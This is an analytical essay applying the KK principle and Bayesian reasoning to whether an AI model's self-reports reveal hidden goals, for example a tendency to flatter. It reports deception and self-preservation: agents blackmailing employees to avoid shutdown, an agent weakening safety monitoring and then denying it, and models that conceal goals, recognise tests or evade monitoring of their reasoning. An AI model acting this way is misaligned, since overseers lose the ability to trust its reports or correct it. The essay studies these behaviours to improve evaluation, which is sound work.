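### The case against the KK principle

When w is 0.65, the assistant knows its goal but isn't in a position to know that it knows, which contradicts the KK principle. At 0.65 it can't rule out 0.55, and at 0.55 it couldn't rule out 0.45, but at 0.65 it can rule out 0.45. The KK principle holds only if, whenever someone can't rule out a second case, and in that case couldn't rule out a third, they can't rule out the third case now either.

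Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, gives a more general version of the unmarked clock to answer the objection that the failure comes from an oversimplified model with a fixed margin. He assumes that the set of possible cases favours no position of the hand over any other, and that distant positions are never harder to rule out than near ones. An observer can still have a bias, such as seeing better around 6 and 12 than around 3 and 9, as long as there are possible observers with the same bias around other positions.

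Suppose the hand points to 4:00 and you can't rule out 4:01. By symmetry, if it pointed to 4:01, you couldn't rule out 4:02. If the KK principle were true, it would follow that you can't rule out 4:02 now, or 4:03, and so on around the dial, so you would have learned nothing by looking at the clock. You could avoid this only by ruling out every position except the true one, and nobody can see that precisely.

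A trained network may lack this symmetry. Suppose an assistant's internal states fell into two basins, with the boundary between them at w = 0.55, and it could always tell which basin it was in but nothing more. Above the boundary, it would know that it puts approval first and know that it knows. The KK principle would hold for this goal, but the goal would not be luminous, because between 0.50 and 0.55 the assistant would put approval first without knowing it.

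### Defences of the principle

As Williamson describes it, the philosopher Daniel Greco's view treats knowledge as a flow of information. When you look at a clock in normal conditions, you enter a state that you would be in only if the clock's hand were within a certain range. This state carries the information that the hand is in that range. It also carries the information that you know this, because the link between the state and the clock holds whenever conditions are normal.

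Williamson objects that what is normal can change. Soon after women gained the vote, it was normal for them to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. He also objects that, on Greco's account, every state carries perfect information about itself. Your total bodily state determines your blood pressure, but you still have to measure it. Similarly, a network's weights determine the value of w, but that doesn't help the assistant report it.

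Williamson's argument starts from the fact that you may be unable to tell each thing in a row from the next, yet easily tell the first from the last. Halpern argues that this pattern may arise in what an agent reports rather than in what it perceives. Suppose the coffee-tasting robot calls two cups equally sweet whenever its sensor readings differ by at most one. It will call cups with readings of 1 and 2 equally sweet, and cups with readings of 2 and 3, but not cups with readings of 1 and 3. The readings themselves don't follow this pattern, because two cups with the same reading as a third always have the same reading as each other. A defender of the KK principle could use this point only by assuming that the robot always knows its own reading, and Williamson's reply about blood pressure applies to that assumption.

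Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, start from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether she needs her address book to send postcards, so she runs through her friends' addresses and concludes that she knows where everyone lives. In effect, she reasons from "X lives at A" to "I know that X lives at A". If she knows the premise, the conclusion has to be true. Das and Salow apply this only to information that people can use in reasoning, so it doesn't cover someone who can dial a friend's number but can't recall it in any other way. An assistant that uses w in its replies but can't draw on it when answering questions would be similar.

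Das and Salow's defence also depends on when two beliefs count as having the same basis. Williamson thinks we should ask instead whether their bases are *similar*. He argues that if moving the hand by one degree left the basis of your belief the same, then moving it by 180 degrees, one degree at a time, would too. Similarity avoids this result because small differences can add up.

Whoever is right, the evaluator gains little by asking the assistant whether it knows. An assistant that wrongly believes accuracy comes first can say "I know that accuracy comes first" just as easily as one whose belief is true.

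Dorst argues in *Abominable KK Failures* that it is absurd to reject the KK principle, which holds that if you know something, you can know that you know it. Suppose Kim knows and is certain that Padua is in Italy, but can't know that she knows it. She should then be certain that if she doesn't know it, Padua is in Italy. But "Even if I don't know it, Padua's in Italy" is a very strange thing to say. She should also accept a bet that is cancelled if she knows where Padua is, and otherwise wins her a cent if it is in Italy and costs her a dollar if it isn't. Yet she could win only if she didn't know where Padua is, in which case it was irrational to accept the bet.

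This is a real drawback of denying the principle, though it matters less when the assistant gives a probability. "I may not know this, but there's a 90% chance that I put approval first" sounds sensible.

Goldstein and Hawthorne's *KK is Wrong Because We Say So* argues against the principle without using margins. Doubting Dudley says that he knows he has hands, but that he lacks the hundredth layer of this knowledge. He believes what he says, and he never believes anything he knows to be false. So he doesn't know that he has the hundredth layer, although he does know that he has hands. A defender of the principle could answer that Dudley is still in a *position* to know it and that only his doubts stop him. An assistant that sincerely believed no AI can know its own goals would be much like Dudley.

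### Are more layers better?

Extra layers of knowing that you know do not always make knowledge more secure. Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* gives a counterexample. You count the people in a lecture room and correctly get 350. With a margin of 5, you know that there are between 345 and 355 people, and you know that you know that there are between 340 and 360. A completely trustworthy oracle then tells you that you did not miscount by between 1 and 5. You can work out that there are exactly 350, and you now have many layers of knowledge that there are at most 355. But the oracle would have told you the same thing if there had been 400 people in the room, so your grounds for thinking that there are at most 355 have not improved.

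Screening could have the same effect on assistants. Suppose a developer withdraws every assistant with w between 0.5 and 0.6 but keeps those above 0.6 in use. An assistant at 0.45 that knew about the screening could then know, through many layers, that it puts accuracy first. But users would still meet as many assistants that flatter them badly. The evaluator can ask how much a report should change her estimate of the assistant's goal, rather than counting layers.

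### What a denial is worth

Suppose that 10% of the models an evaluator tests have a certain hidden goal. When she asks about it, 60% of those models deny having it, as do 98% of the models without it. Out of 1,000 models, 60 of the 100 with the goal deny it, as do 882 of the 900 without it. Of these 942 denials, 60 are false, so a denial lowers the probability that a model has the goal from 10% to 6.4%. The other 58 models say they have the goal, and 40 of them do, so an admission raises the probability from 10% to 69%.

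The size of the change depends on how much more likely the answer is from one kind of model than from the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the answer with the goal / chance of the answer without it)

An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial. Models with the goal are 20 times as likely to admit it as models without it (40% against 2%). Nearly every model denies having the goal, so a denial is only 1.6 times as likely from a model without it (98% against 60%). Since 90% of the models lack the goal, a denial raises the probability that a model lacks it only from 90% to 94%.

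The table varies how often models with the goal deny it and keeps the other figures the same.

| Models with the goal that deny it | Probability of the goal after a denial | Probability of the goal after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 69% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 84% |

Training models to be more candid therefore mainly makes their denials more informative. The strength of an admission as evidence depends mostly on how rarely models make false ones. If 10% of models without the goal claimed to have it, an admission would raise the probability that a model has the goal to only 31%. The false confessions that some honesty training produces may seem harmless, but they make admissions weaker evidence.

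The calculation is the same whether a model denies its goal because it is lying or because it doesn't know it has the goal. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. In practice, the 60% is the hardest figure to find. Researchers can estimate it from models with implanted goals, but a goal that arose by accident may be weaker and harder for the model to report.

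### What questionnaires leave out

Many safety tests collect such reports by describing situations to a model and asking what it would do or which action is right, then combine the answers into a score. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that these scores are a poor guide to what the same model will do as an agent, when software gives it tools, memory and a stream of information to act on.

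In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has access to the company's files. It then asks, "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" An agent in that situation would instead see a chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a competitor and an email about an upgrade. It would have to notice on its own that it could copy itself, and then do so through a series of commands, each of which might look harmless. Similarly, asking the assistant whether it puts pleasing people above accuracy points out a conflict that it would have to notice on its own when a user shares the first chapter of a novel.

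A personality questionnaire is useful only if people who describe themselves as outgoing also behave that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that this link between self-description and behavior is unproven for models, and they give several reasons to doubt it. For instance, a model asked what it would do if it received a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat its safety training) answers differently from a model that has just received one.

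They also cite experiments in which models behaved differently in chat than as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that after standard training on human feedback, a misaligned model did well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Lynch and colleagues found that agents from all the leading developers would blackmail employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases, though their users had asked for nothing harmful.

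These experiments show that good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agents. They are less direct evidence about self-reports, because refusing a request is not the same as predicting what one would do as an agent. Blandfort and Pawar's study is more direct, since it compared what models did with what they predicted from a description of the situation, and found almost no correlation. Some of the other evidence is even weaker. In one experiment, access to tools raised a model's accuracy on questions about dates to 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that agents can do more, but it doesn't show that they have different priorities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary.

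Even a questionnaire that worked for one agent might not work for another, because companies that rent access to a model can build their own software around it. The developer often doesn't control how they do this.

### What developers rely on

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model and how risky the developer judges the model to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's earlier rating of very low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore changed because of what models did rather than how they described themselves. The risk was still rated low three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

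*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card that followed in November. The alignment topics include cheating during training, impossible tasks, escapes from restricted environments, behaviour in pilot use, and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Automated interviews with the model are covered under model welfare.

Interviews have a more natural place in welfare assessments. An evaluator can test whether a model cheats by giving it an impossible task and watching what it does, but she has no equally direct test of whether it is content. The lack of a direct test doesn't make the model's answers more reliable. When Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate their happiness, the ratings often tracked some other state more closely than happiness. Mowshowitz found few surprises in the welfare assessment, but a new model could also give familiar answers because its developer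 trained it much like earlier models.

### Asking in better ways

Asking a question several times can tell an evaluator more, but it reduces only the error that varies from one answer to the next. In the example with the hidden goal, if each answer were independent of the others, three denials would lower the probability that the model has the goal to 2.5%, while one admission and two denials would raise it to 45%. But if each model always gives the same answer, the second and third denials add no information, and the probability stays at 6.4%.

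An evaluator can also check for errors by rewording the question. If a model gives conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models' answers varied with changes that didn't affect the meaning, and neither larger models nor further training solved the problem. However, an assistant that has learned to recite "accuracy comes first" will pass this test, so the evaluator also needs versions of the question that have different right answers. She could ask about creative writing and factual questions separately, or reverse the question so that "yes" no longer sounds flattering.

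Asking a model how confident it is helps if models with the goal deny it less firmly than models without it. If half of the denials from models with the goal are "almost certainly not" and half are "probably not", while 90% of the denials from other models are "almost certainly not", then the probability that a model has the goal is 3.6% after the firm answer and 25% after the hesitant one. An evaluator who received only a plain "no" could not tell these cases apart. Ferrara found such a difference in a model that always gave the same answer.

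To check for self-knowledge, the evaluator should also compare the model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of the same behaviour. If the predictions agree, she shouldn't count them as independent evidence, since both models may be repeating what people commonly say about AI assistants.

### When the model recognises the test

Behavioural tests don't rely on what a model says, but the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The card for Mythos 5.2 gives the share of test conversations in which internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports this share as 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.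 Without that information, readers can't tell whether the tests make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose that a behavioural test catches half of the models with the hidden goal and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a model has denied the goal and then passes the test, the probability that it has the goal falls from 6.4% to 3.5%. This assumes that models that hide the goal by denying it are as easy to catch as other models that have it. If they recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, passing lowers the probability only to 6.1%. The test is most informative when a model that conceals its goal in conversation has no reason to think that anyone is watching. Interviewing a model about its goals is less likely to meet this condition, because the question itself suggests a test.

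### Readings of internal activity

Evaluators can also look inside the network for signs of a goal or of test awareness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another copy to rebuild the state from the description. Both copies earn more reward the closer the rebuilt state is to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

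Such a description may leave out or distort something, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. These checks matter more because the describing network starts as a copy of the model being examined and may share some of its blind spots.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, read individual neurons instead. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison needs an earlier version without the behaviour, so it would help less with a tendency to flatter that was there from the start. In another experiment, most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it rather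 than remove it. So a model's statement that it knows nothing about a subject is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Internal readings are becoming more important because evaluators may soon learn less from the reasoning models write before they answer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

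A reading of w would have some error too, but it could still improve on the assistant's report. If the two estimates were equally precise and their errors were independent, averaging them would reduce the typical error by about 30%. If both estimates came from the same mistaken picture of what assistants are like, averaging would not help. To find out which is the case, the evaluator could check whether the report and the reading both change in a network whose developers had deliberately raised w by a known amount.
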